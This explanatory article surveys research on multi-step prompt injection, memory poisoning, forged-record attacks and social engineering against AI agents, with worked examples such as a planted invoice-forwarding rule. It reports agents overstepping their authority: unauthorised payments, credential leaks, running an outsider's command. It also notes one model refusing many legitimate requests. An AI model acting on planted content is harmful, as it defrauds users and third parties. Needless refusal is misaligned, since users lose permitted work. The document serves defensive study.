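# Attacks on AI agents that spread across tools and sessions

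## What does it mean for an attack to spread across tools and sessions?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a mail client, a calendar or a banking service, and act on the results. People use agents to sort email, book travel, prepare expense reports and write code. For this work, agents read a lot of text that the user did not write, some of which may come from an attacker. In the simplest attack, one email or web page contains a malicious instruction and the agent follows it immediately. An attacker can also divide the attack among several inputs, or plant something in the agent's notes that takes effect weeks later. No single message then needs to look malicious, so a safeguard that checks messages one by one can miss the attack.

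### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. A program combines the user's request with the developer's standing instructions and sends the resulting text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run an operation such as opening a file. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. If the agent opens an email at step three, the email is therefore still in the prompt when the model chooses step four, in the same stream of text as the user's request.

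A session is one run of an agent with its own working context. By default nothing carries over: Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, describes sessions that start with a fresh context and lose their state when they end. An agent that forgets everything is of limited use, so developers add persistent memory, meaning notes, files or a searchable database that the agent can write in one session and read in a later one. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, put the difference in a formula. What the model receives at any step is

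*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

where *I* stands for the developer's instructions, *H* for the history of the present session, *q* for the current input and *p* for whatever the agent has read back from storage. *A* is the procedure that assembles these pieces. Ending the session erases *H*. It leaves the storage alone, and with it every note, workspace file, database entry or application record from which a later session may draw its own *p*.

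Products differ in who decides what to save to memory. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests changes to a directory of memory files and checks that directory before starting a task. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test bench for attacks on agent memory, a program passes the request, replies, tool calls and tool results to a memory system after each session, and that system may extract, rewrite or merge them. Text from a stranger's email can therefore reach memory without the model choosing to save it, and may later look like something the agent knows.

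### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the model will read. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, typing text meant to override the developer's instructions. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on the code-completion product GitHub Copilot, and on mock assistants with access to email, an address book and a small memory. In one mock-up, a malicious email caused the assistant to forward that email to the user's contacts. These demonstrations show that such attacks can work but provide little evidence of how often they do.

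David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives a simpler case. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in his CV that instructs the model to approve him. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and can only write a document that it will process.

Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it holds one party's authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has less. The recruiter's software can advance candidates because the recruiter can, and the hidden line causes it to use that authority for the applicant. An agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account has more authority that can be misused in this way.

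Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. They can also fix SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, because databases can accept input in a way that prevents it from running as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in line between instruction and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. His diagnosis fits *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week laboratory trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents that had email, chat, persistent memory and control of a computer. Its eleven case studies include agents that complied with people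 who were not their owners.

### Delayed, composed and gradual attacks

In an ordinary injection, the agent reads one piece of content containing the attacker's instruction, and the effect follows in the same session. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built a standard test suite on this pattern. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to produce 629 cases, each of which takes place within a single session. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 cases.

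A **delayed attack** starts in one session and takes effect in a later one. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an expense report. The records name Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but an imported note names Harbor Clearing for future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. Somebody then deletes the note. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent produces a complete and tidy one with Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

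Getting attacker-supplied content into storage like this is called memory poisoning. Xie and colleagues divide the resulting attack into four stages: injection, when the content enters the system; persistence, when some form of it outlasts the session; incorporation, when a later session reads it back; and activation, when it changes what the agent does. The attack can fail at any stage, so a test of delayed attacks has to look at two or more moments. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) therefore measures the writing of the memory separately from its retrieval. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that an agent may act on a planted falsehood weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker.

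The idea dates from the earliest work on indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues gave a mock assistant a simple store for notes, and an injection caused it to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation. The injection then took effect again, though it only made the assistant answer in a pirate accent. An agent that checks its notes before every task, as Claude does with Anthropic's memory tool, would read the saved attack without the user asking.

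A **composed attack** consists of parts that each look harmless and do harm only together. For example, an assistant may routinely look up tomorrow's appointments and send emails. If text from an outsider gets it to email those appointments to a stranger, the assistant leaks information, but a check on either step alone would find nothing unusual.

A **gradual attack** starts with harmless contact or small requests and escalates. Greshake and colleagues recorded one on Bing Chat, where a planted instruction gave the chatbot the goal of learning the user's real name but did not specify a method. When the user asked about the weather, the chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans for the next day and the user's job. After the user said "journalist", it asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name. In this example, the attacker used the chatbot to target the user. An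 outsider can also target the agent itself with a series of growing requests.

The patterns can overlap (a composed attack may keep one of its parts in memory for a month), but they leave different evidence. In the expense example, a single note contains the whole malicious rule, which reads like a bookkeeping convention, and the session where the harm occurs contains only a clean request and a memory. The evidence of the appointment leak is in the link between two steps, while in the journalist example it is in the direction of the questions.

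### How common are these patterns in the research?

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos* (a different paper from the laboratory trial of the same name), reviewed the literature up to July 2026. From 98 sources they extracted 284 distinct attacks on agents, and they sorted these into eight classes by the mechanism that makes each attack work. For five of the classes they report what sets the attacks off, or how they spread:

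| Class | Attacks | Activation or spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and action-layer attacks | 70 | 53 when the agent selects or calls a tool |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 52 when the agent processes the attacker's content |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 31 when the agent retrieves or recalls the content |
| Backdoors | 19 | 19 when a preset trigger appears |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 18 involve spread from one agent to another |

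The remaining classes cover add-on skills and the software supply chain (51 attacks), agents that write code or operate a computer (24), and manipulation of an agent's goals and plans (11). The eight counts add up to 284.

In the memory and backdoor classes, 50 of the 53 attacks depend on a later retrieval or trigger. Those 50 make up just under 18% of the whole collection. The share of delayed attacks would be higher if it included poisoned tools and skills, which can also lie dormant, but Truong-Le and colleagues don't give that total. In 15 of the 34 memory attacks, the attacker's aims include lasting control over the agent.

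Other details are reasons to lower the figure. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor, by definition, stays inactive until it is triggered. Much the same is true of memory poisoning, since an attack counts as memory poisoning only if corrupted storage is essential to it. An agent can also retrieve planted content in the session in which it was planted. And 13 of the attacks combine a preset trigger with tampering in a model's weights, add-on weights or templates, which someone who can only send an email can't do. Ten attacks use the combination closest to the expense example, in which content enters when the agent writes to its own memory and takes effect when the agent recalls it.

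The exact figures are uncertain. Two coders working separately found 367 different attack records between them, but only 164 were on both lists before the reviewers reconciled them. The coders assigned the same class to about 79% of the 159 shared records that could be compared. The counts also describe what researchers have written about, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do. Still, the review supports the conclusion that delayed activation is a well-documented pattern with several known routes.

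Composed and gradual attacks are less well documented. The class for manipulated goals and plans, which includes tasks redirected through valid-looking substeps, is based on four papers. Some multi-agent attacks also combine innocuous messages. None of the eight classes is specifically about gradual escalation.

### The outsider and the dishonest customer

In nearly all of these examples, the attacker is an outsider who can only write content that the agent will read. Xie and colleagues specify that the outsider can place text in a web page, a document or a tool's output, but cannot edit the agent's memory directly, change its instructions or force it to look up a particular note. The outsider also need not know what the user will ask for later. Some earlier research assumed an attacker with much more access. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, requires privileged access to the store that it corrupts,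 so its success rates do not measure what an outsider could achieve.

The outsider's victim is usually the user, but Wang and colleagues also count the owners of a shared workspace and people outside it as possible victims. In their expense example, Northstar Travel could lose a payment even though it never dealt with the agent.

Another kind of attacker is a dishonest customer who wants the agent's help with something its provider forbids. He splits the job over several sessions or accounts so that each request looks acceptable. This is not a confused deputy attack, because the agent is working for the person whose authority it holds, so limiting what strangers' text can make an agent do does not stop him. He still matters for monitoring, because the provider has to connect requests that look harmless individually, possibly across accounts that appear to belong to different people. He will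 also try to keep his sessions from being linked, whereas the victim of an outside attacker has a reason to let somebody examine their history.

### Why products check one message at a time

A per-message filter checks one message, tool result or action without using earlier ones. Developers can place it at several points in the agent's loop. A filter that checks only the user's input misses indirect injection. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat acted on web page text of a kind it would have blocked in the chat box. Developers can also put the check just before a tool runs, as *StepGuard* (2026) does when it tests guard models on AgentDojo. Such a check is a per-message filter only if it ignores the earlier steps.

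Filters work this way partly for speed, since the agent has to wait for each result. Two of the four open-source filters that Xie and colleagues tested have 86 million parameters, about 1% as many as Llama-3.1-8B, one of the agent models in the study.

Rereading the full history at every step also takes more computation. In a session of 100 messages of equal length, a filter that checks each message once processes 100 messages' worth of text, while a check that rereads the full history at every step processes 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050. Bolin describes the same quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends to its model, and the remedy, which is to store and reuse the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. A history-reading check could do the same, so the extra computation is probably not prohibitive within one session.

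Privacy is a harder problem to solve through engineering. Codex resends the conversation with each request partly so that OpenAI can serve customers who have chosen zero data retention, under which the company does not store their data. A check on OpenAI's side could therefore read the current session without storing anything, at least until Codex condenses a long history into a summary. It could not read earlier sessions unless someone had stored them.

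## How does outside content come to be treated as the agent's own knowledge?

Agents with persistent memory seldom keep the whole transcript of a session. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that many practical agents instead use a language model to condense it into short memories. These memories tend to keep facts and preferences but omit who supplied them. In a later session, the agent reads a sentence about the user and cannot tell from it whether the information came from the user or a stranger. The missing record of where information came from and what it was derived from is called its provenance.

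### Storing and retrieving

*MemoryDojo* reduces agent memory to two equations. The first describes writing:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Here *τ*ₜ is the trajectory of session *t*: the user's request, the tool calls, their results and the final reply. *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it, and *U* is the procedure that turns the two into the new memory. The second equation describes reading:

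*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The retrieval procedure *ρ* returns text *c*ₜ, which goes into the prompt with the user's new request *x*ₜ before the model starts work.

An email that the agent opens in session 5 is part of *τ*₅. Whatever *U* keeps of it is in *M*₅, where the agent can find it in session 6 without opening the email. The definition of *U* does not require it to store the sender with what it keeps. Even when the store holds both a sentence and its source, *ρ* can return the sentence alone.

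A loss at the first step is also hard to undo. Suppose two sessions differ only in who made a certain statement, the user in *τ*⁺ or a stranger in *τ*⁻. If *U*(*M*, *τ*⁺) = *U*(*M*, *τ*⁻), the two memories are identical, and no later search or filter that uses only the memory and the new request can tell the cases apart. Doing so would require the original trajectory. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a related proof by Louck, who concludes that a system must attach a statement's origin when it writes the memory.

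### An email about invoices

*MemoryDojo* gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a particular address. An agent with memory may save this as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, whereas an agent without memory might leak only one.

The user asks the agent to catch up on the mail, and the agent opens the attacker's message. The program adds it to the prompt as a tool result, with the sender's address. The prompt still shows where the message came from, although the label "tool result" is the same for a message from the user's accountant as for one from a stranger. When the session ends, the memory system summarizes it, and one of the resulting notes describes how the user handles invoices. The note omits the sender and the fact that the user never asked for invoices to be handled that way. Weeks later, the user asks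 the agent to bill a client. The memory search finds the note because it is about invoices, the program adds it to the prompt alongside the request, and the agent sends a copy of the invoice to the attacker.

A per-message filter could sit at any of these stages:

| Stage | What the filter has to judge | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An outsider's email that mentions a preference of the user's | Whether the user ever expressed it |
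| Storing | A short note about the user's invoices | The sender of the email |
| Retrieval | The same note, beside a genuine request to bill a client | The sender, and the session that produced the note |
| Action | An outgoing invoice, sent in line with a stored preference | Any link between the address and the outsider |

The filter has its best chance of catching the attack when the agent reads the email, because it still has the sender's address. But honest emails also report other people's preferences. A secretary may well write that the boss wants invoices copied to the accounts department. At the last stage, a filter could stop every invoice being sent to an unfamiliar address. This would catch the attack, but it would also interrupt the user whenever a real client changed address.

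### What memory writers drop

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a statement's source is lost when an agent saves it to memory. They built 350 pairs of session histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same statement comes from a third party's report, a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. The researchers then ran seven memory-writing procedures, mostly adapted from widely used memory systems, on seven language models.

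In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of the unendorsed statements turned into memories that implied more authority than their source had. A third party's report became a fact in the user's profile, an external procedure became a standing rule, and an assistant's suggestion became the user's decision. The invoice email belongs to another category, in which an outside suggestion becomes a user preference. On average, 17.8% of the unendorsed statements gained authority in this way. The writers kept only 26.0% of the unendorsed statements in any form, so more than two thirds of those they kept had gained authority. The one combination with no such cases had none because it kept none of the 350 statements. Average rates by model ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

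Xu and colleagues found much higher rates. In their cases derived from AgentDojo, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation, even where few of the attacks succeeded. The memories were written by open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which the researchers prompted to write helpful memories without mentioning that they should track how far to trust a source. The content was also written to attack the agent, whereas Zhan and colleagues mostly placed plain statements in ordinary customer-service histories. The rate for a given product probably depends on its model and instructions at least as much as on the attacker.

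This can happen without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested how ordinary summarisers and memory compressors handled a claim explicitly marked as unverified. The summarisers lost that status in 10–13% of their outputs. The compressors, all small open models, lost it in 36% to 90% of theirs, depending on the model. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied claims that really came from the user, across sixteen models and two agent frameworks. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference. An attacker who plants a false preference exploits this existing tendency.

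*Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that provenance is unavoidably lost in the summaries that agents write when a session grows too long. The summariser has to process everything in the window, and flattening it destroys the provenance, so there is no separate storage decision to intercept. An experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests that much of this loss is avoidable, at least in memory notes. When they required the writer to keep the statement in question, 55.8% of the unendorsed statements gained authority. When they also told it to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the writer kept about as many statements as before (82.5% against 83.5%). A short note evidently has room for its source, and most writers in the main test had not been told to include it. The remaining tenth still matters because the label depends on how a model reads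 text that an attacker may have written.

### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* sorts the writing step into four channels, according to what starts a write and what decides its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to save something | The text itself |
| Standing policy | Any incoming content, under a developer's instruction to save what seems useful | The model's judgement of what fits the policy |
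| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task, a recovered error or a correction | The agent's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

Only the first channel depends on content that resembles a command. In the other three, the agent can store an outsider's content because it looks relevant, important or useful, which is also why it stores legitimate content.

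The study lists nine weaknesses that leave these channels open: two in the models, two in the prompts and five in the system design. Three directly concern where content came from. A model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from once its context contains several sources. Compaction prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. And systems usually save whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first.

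This matters more when an agent saves content freely. The study ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged across attack types, the planted content reached memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, which reached memory in 8.33% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.50% on Hermes. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters. These results cover one model in a somewhat simplified setting. For email, chat and web pages, the test placed the content directly in the prompt, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

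Compaction can erase the record of where outside content came from, even in an agent with no memory feature. Every long session goes through compaction, according to *Compaction Laundering*, so this can happen during a single task. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* mentions a Codex user's report that, with no attacker involved, a summary had recast the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation.

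A summary can also contain a malicious instruction that appears in none of its sources. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes work in which a filter passed several fragments because none contained a complete malicious instruction. The agent's own summariser then joined them into one. Checking the sources therefore could not settle whether the summary was safe.

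The fourth channel stores procedures, which the agent will carry out, not just consult. On Hermes, a saved procedure can also grow through revisions. The system treats any step that ran without an error as validated, even if it came from an outsider, and builds later revisions around it.

### Back into the prompt

Agents differ in how they bring stored text back into the prompt. OpenClaw retrieves memories when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt, alongside the developer's instructions, at the start of each session. A sentence saved from a stranger's web page can therefore end up in the most trusted part of the prompt without anyone deciding to trust it.

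On average, 64.70% of the planted entries that reached memory influenced a follow-up session on Hermes, compared with 17.40% on OpenClaw. Counting the attempts that never reached memory, about 43% of all attempts on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw influenced a follow-up session. These estimates multiply the share of entries that reached memory by the share of those that influenced a follow-up session for each kind of attack, then average the results.

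Xie and colleagues found a similar divide in 486 cross-session cases. Planted content always reached the model in the later session if it was somewhere the agent loaded automatically, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for it. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded, though the rate varied with the attacker's goal. Attempts to plant false facts worked 73.6% of the time and attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%. Attempts to shift its preferences when choosing between options worked only 6.8% of the time, largely because the agent kept to its existing decision criteria. In these tests the agent received the attacker's material as a request at the start of the first session, which is more direct than a line in an email, so the figures may overstate an outsider's chances.

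Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from authority for it to influence an action, which a plain search does not. In the invoice case, the search correctly finds that the note is about invoices, but that relevance doesn't give the note authority to decide where invoices go. Zhan and colleagues tested how stored content influences actions by giving seven models a memory stripped of its source and a task that depended on it. The models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. When a complete system had to write and retrieve the memory itself, the rate was 16.9%, because many of the statements were lost before the model could act on them.

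The damage can then compound, because acting on the original note can create a new memory. When the agent forwards an invoice, that action becomes part of the session's trajectory, and *U* may save a memory that the agent copied an invoice to this address. The new memory is true, and its immediate source is the agent's own conduct. *MemoryDojo* calls this propagation and observed it in all five memory systems it tested, even though the test bench leaves retrieved memories out of what it writes back. Deleting the original note would not remove the new memory. A useful provenance record therefore has to trace the whole chain of derivation, because a record of only the latest source would list the agent in this case.

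### The comparison with websites

Xie and colleagues call the whole pattern cross-session stored prompt injection, after stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. In that attack, someone posts a comment that contains program code. A poorly secured site saves the comment and later sends it to other visitors, whose browsers run the code as if the site had written it, even if the attacker left long ago. An agent's memory resembles the site's database because content written in one session takes effect in another with more authority than its writer had.

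The comparison helps explain the timing but is misleading about the remedy. A website can encode a comment so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. Language models have no equivalent encoding, for the reason David C gives about SQL injection. A script also generally has to stay intact to work, whereas a memory system may completely paraphrase an email and still preserve its effect, so a search of the store for the attacker's original words could find nothing.

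For this second difference, Xie and colleagues borrow another idea from security, taint propagation. An analyst marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through every operation until the data reaches something sensitive, such as a payment. This is feasible in ordinary programs because each operation has defined inputs and outputs. But when a language model writes a summary, every sentence could in principle depend on everything in the prompt. Marking the whole summary as untrusted is safe but prevents the agent from acting on most of it, while marking single sentences requires working out which input each one came from.

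### State that is not called memory

Switching off an agent's memory feature would not close the route, because files, databases and connected applications outlast a session too.

If an agent creates a calendar entry from an emailed meeting notice, the calendar may well list the user's account as the creator, since the agent acts through that account. If it updates a supplier's bank details from an attached document, the database row will show the new number and perhaps the time of the change, but probably not the document. In both cases, an agent in the next session finds an ordinary business record. So does any colleague who opens the calendar or the database, and people have even less reason than an agent to ask whether the record came from a stranger's email.

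Moving content from one place to another, such as from a chat to a file, can give it more influence over an agent without any change in wording. Chen and colleagues call this migration. A remark in a chat has little influence, but the same remark in a project's instruction file may govern every later session, and in a shared file it may govern other people's agents as well. To know what outsiders can influence, an organisation would have to follow content through all the places where it is stored, most of which were designed for people to type into.

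### Forged records

In the cases so far, the content's origin was correct at first and was lost later. An attacker can also falsify the origin when the agent first reads the content. In an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. The program keeps the two in separate fields, but the model receives both as text and has to infer where one ends and the other begins. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed that text inside one message can pass for a separate message from someone the user trusts. They call this attack agent data injection.

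The forged record need not contain instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions in emails does not help much. When the user asks for a summary of what a manager wrote, or for a fix that a project's maintainer recommended, the agent does the task as requested but uses false data.

Choi and colleagues first asked six models simple questions about the output of tools, such as who had written the first comment. The models returned the attacker's version in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on structured records such as emails and comments, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web pages. They then added 108 forged-record attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. With no added defence, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 conventional injections, which plant commands rather than records. A widely used input filter flagged 326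 of the conventional injections and none of the forged records. Only one of the defences they tried, a strict form of tracking where data came from, stopped every forgery, but the agent then completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

The attack also worked on products. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran an outsider's command on the developer's machine after mistaking the outsider's comment for the maintainer's. They also merged a harmful code change, relying on a review step that had never taken place. The coding agents asked for approval first, but they based their explanation to the user on the forged record, so a careful user would have read that the maintainer had recommended the command. Three web agents, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, clicked a page element the attacker had chosen. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

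Forged records make it harder to fix the problems above by having the agent note the source of whatever it saves. If the model misreads who sent a message, the agent will save the wrong name, and a later session will load a false preference attributed to a trusted colleague. The source would have to come from the mail service's own record of the sender, stored where neither the model nor the message can change it.

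## Does an agent, or its user, become less careful as trust builds?

Accounts of gradual attacks often say that the attacker builds trust before making the harmful request. This can mean three things. The model may comply more readily when the prompt shows a history of friendly dealings. The agent's formal permissions may widen as the user adds commands to an allow-list or tells the program not to ask again. The user may also start approving whatever the agent proposes out of habit. Permissions clearly accumulate, and there is fair evidence that users grow less careful over a long session. There is much less evidence that models become more trusting than the success rates of long attacks suggest.

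### What a friendly history does to the model

Earlier messages can influence a model only through its prompt, so trust must mean roughly that a request is more likely to succeed after a friendly history than after a neutral one of the same length.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models against realistic social engineering, which works through impersonation and pressure. Each agent acted for a user in a simulated world of more than 30 applications, including ones for payments, shopping, chat and work. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, could only send messages from outside. It posed as someone the user had reason to help, chatted, made small requests before larger ones and changed its approach after a refusal. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked credentials.

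Half of the 320 tasks were in Chinese and half in English. On the Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the English tasks, which left out GPT-6, they ranged from 38.8% against Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% against Seed 2.0. Every model verified less than a third of the attacker's claims that it had the chance to check. Some of the resistance was indiscriminate. GPT-5.4 gave way in only 18.1% of the Chinese tasks, but it also refused 45% of legitimate requests from the user's real contacts.

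He and colleagues then repeated the tasks with the attacker adding direct instructions to the agent, as in ordinary prompt injection. On the Chinese tasks, this raised the attack success rate from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 and from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected text revealed the attack. The average loss fell for most models, even some against which the attack succeeded more often, because agents tended to either pay a small sum quickly or refuse outright, which cut short the attacker's escalation. Qwen3-8B's average loss per task, for example, fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891.

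These results show that patient impersonation works on many agents, but not that it works by building trust, because no version of the test had the attacker skip the conversation and ask for the full amount at once. Attacks succeed more often in the harder tasks, which have longer chains of requests (five to eight, against one to three). But in those tasks the attacker also knows more about the user, and the agent either can't reach anyone to check the story or reaches an accomplice. He and colleagues attribute the higher success rate mainly to the loss of verification. They explain escalation partly by the agents judging each request on its own and never adding up the total. An agent that had forgotten the friendly conversation would make the same mistake, so this part of the explanation doesn't depend on trust.

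*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that advised a user instead of acting for one. Five models read 300 prewritten conversations between a renter and a housing contact, each split into up to five parts. Of these conversations, 240 were scams. After each part, the model chose to continue, verify, warn or stop. None explicitly endorsed the harmful step, but the share of scams in which they intervened ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 96.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

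If a plausible conversation made the models less careful, they should have done worse turn by turn than when they read the finished transcript in one go, but only some did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified what was wrong in 81.3% of scams at its first intervention, against 63.3% from the full transcript. For GPT-4o the figures were 34.2% and 49.6%. Xu and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to any single factor, since the turn-by-turn version also gave the model several chances to flag the scam.

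When GPT-4o intervened, it always did so before the contact made the dangerous request. In the other 107 scams, it let the conversation continue to the end, even after the request. This timing could suggest misplaced trust, but a gradual build-up can't be the reason in two of the four scam types, because GPT-4o also chose to continue in every case of those types when it read the whole transcript at once.

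### Several turns against a single attempt

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared long attacks with short ones more directly. The benchmark contains 644 cases and five kinds of attack, and the paper also tested a one-shot version of one kind, indirect prompt injection. The one-shot attack was a standard AgentDojo message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The long attack split the harmful task into steps, tied them to the user's real task and spread them over up to five turns in the material the agent read.

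| Model | Success with one message | Success with up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The long attack did better than the single message against five of the six models, though only slightly better against Gemini 3 Flash. The single message is a fixed template from 2024, while the long attack is written for the case at hand by another model, which revises it in response to what the agent does. The long attack's advantage could therefore come from better writing, adaptation or extra chances, as well as from the number of turns.

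Extra chances alone can do a lot. Suppose that each turn has the same probability *h* of success, whatever came before. After *n* turns the attacker has succeeded with probability

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 27.5% at every turn, the attack succeeds within five turns 80% of the time, almost exactly the result for GPT-4o. Success against GPT-4o rose as Jiang and colleagues allowed more turns, but it would have risen even if the agent were no more trusting at turn five than at turn one. If trust were accumulating, *h* itself would rise from turn to turn, and it would rise more after friendly messages than after neutral ones.

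The other results are mixed. Against Qwen 3, success levelled off at about 90% by the third turn, so the last turns, when trust should have been greatest, added little. But only the hardest cases were left by then, which would also flatten the curve. Against GPT-5.1, five independent tries at the template's 2.1% success rate would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, less than half the observed 21.5%. Something besides repetition helped there, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was spreading out the attack or the better text.

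AgentLAB also includes a multi-turn attack that doesn't need trust. In its composed attacks, a dishonest user asks for a series of tool calls that each look harmless, so the model has little reason to refuse them, even from a stranger. These attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while attempts to persuade the same model to do the whole forbidden task succeeded 27.2% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the composed attacks had up to 20 turns and the persuasion attempts only seven.

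### Familiarity and earlier agreements

The closest thing to a controlled test is in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026). In its test scenario, an agent agrees with a second agent to prepare a short briefing. The second agent later proposes releasing the briefing outside the organisation, which the user has not approved. Boots ran 60 matched pairs with the same history, proposal and permissions. In one version of each pair, the second agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. The first agent requested the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 cases without that appeal and in 58 with it.

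The difference came from the appeal to the agreement, not from longer exposure or familiarity, because both versions were equally long and had the same history of cooperation. Boots also ran the test with no earlier agreement, and the agent made the unauthorised request in all 60 cases. If anything, then, a cooperative history went with less compliance, though Boots treats this comparison as secondary because it changes more than one thing.

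Two features of the experiment limit what these numbers show. The agents all ran on Qwen3-4B, a very small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Also, the version without the appeal had a neutral sentence in its place, inviting the agent to judge the proposal on its merits, so some of the gap may come from that reminder rather than from the appeal.

Boots also reports a result relevant to the provenance records discussed earlier. In a separate set of attacks, showing the agent where a report came from raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Giving it checks on the evidence and on the scope of its permission instead lowered the rate to 15%. The second agent's identity was genuine throughout, so an agent can correctly identify who it is dealing with and still be wrong about what that party may ask for.

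*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) tested larger models, though all three are among their makers' smaller, cheaper ones. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, released between August and December 2025. The prompts asked for help making regulated drugs, in ordinary chat without tools. Some used one of seven categories of persuasion, while control prompts used none. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

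Commitment (getting the model to grant a smaller related request first) had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Liking, the category nearest to friendliness, raised it only from 19% to 26%. Meincke and colleagues caution that the size of each effect depends a good deal on the wording, so these figures aren't a ranking of tactics.

The commitment result is also less controlled than it looks, because in the published example the persuasion version has an earlier exchange and the control has none. The model might be keeping to its earlier choice, following the topic already in its prompt, or simply responding to having another turn. Controls with an earlier exchange of the same length on an unrelated subject, or with one in which the model refused, would help separate these explanations.

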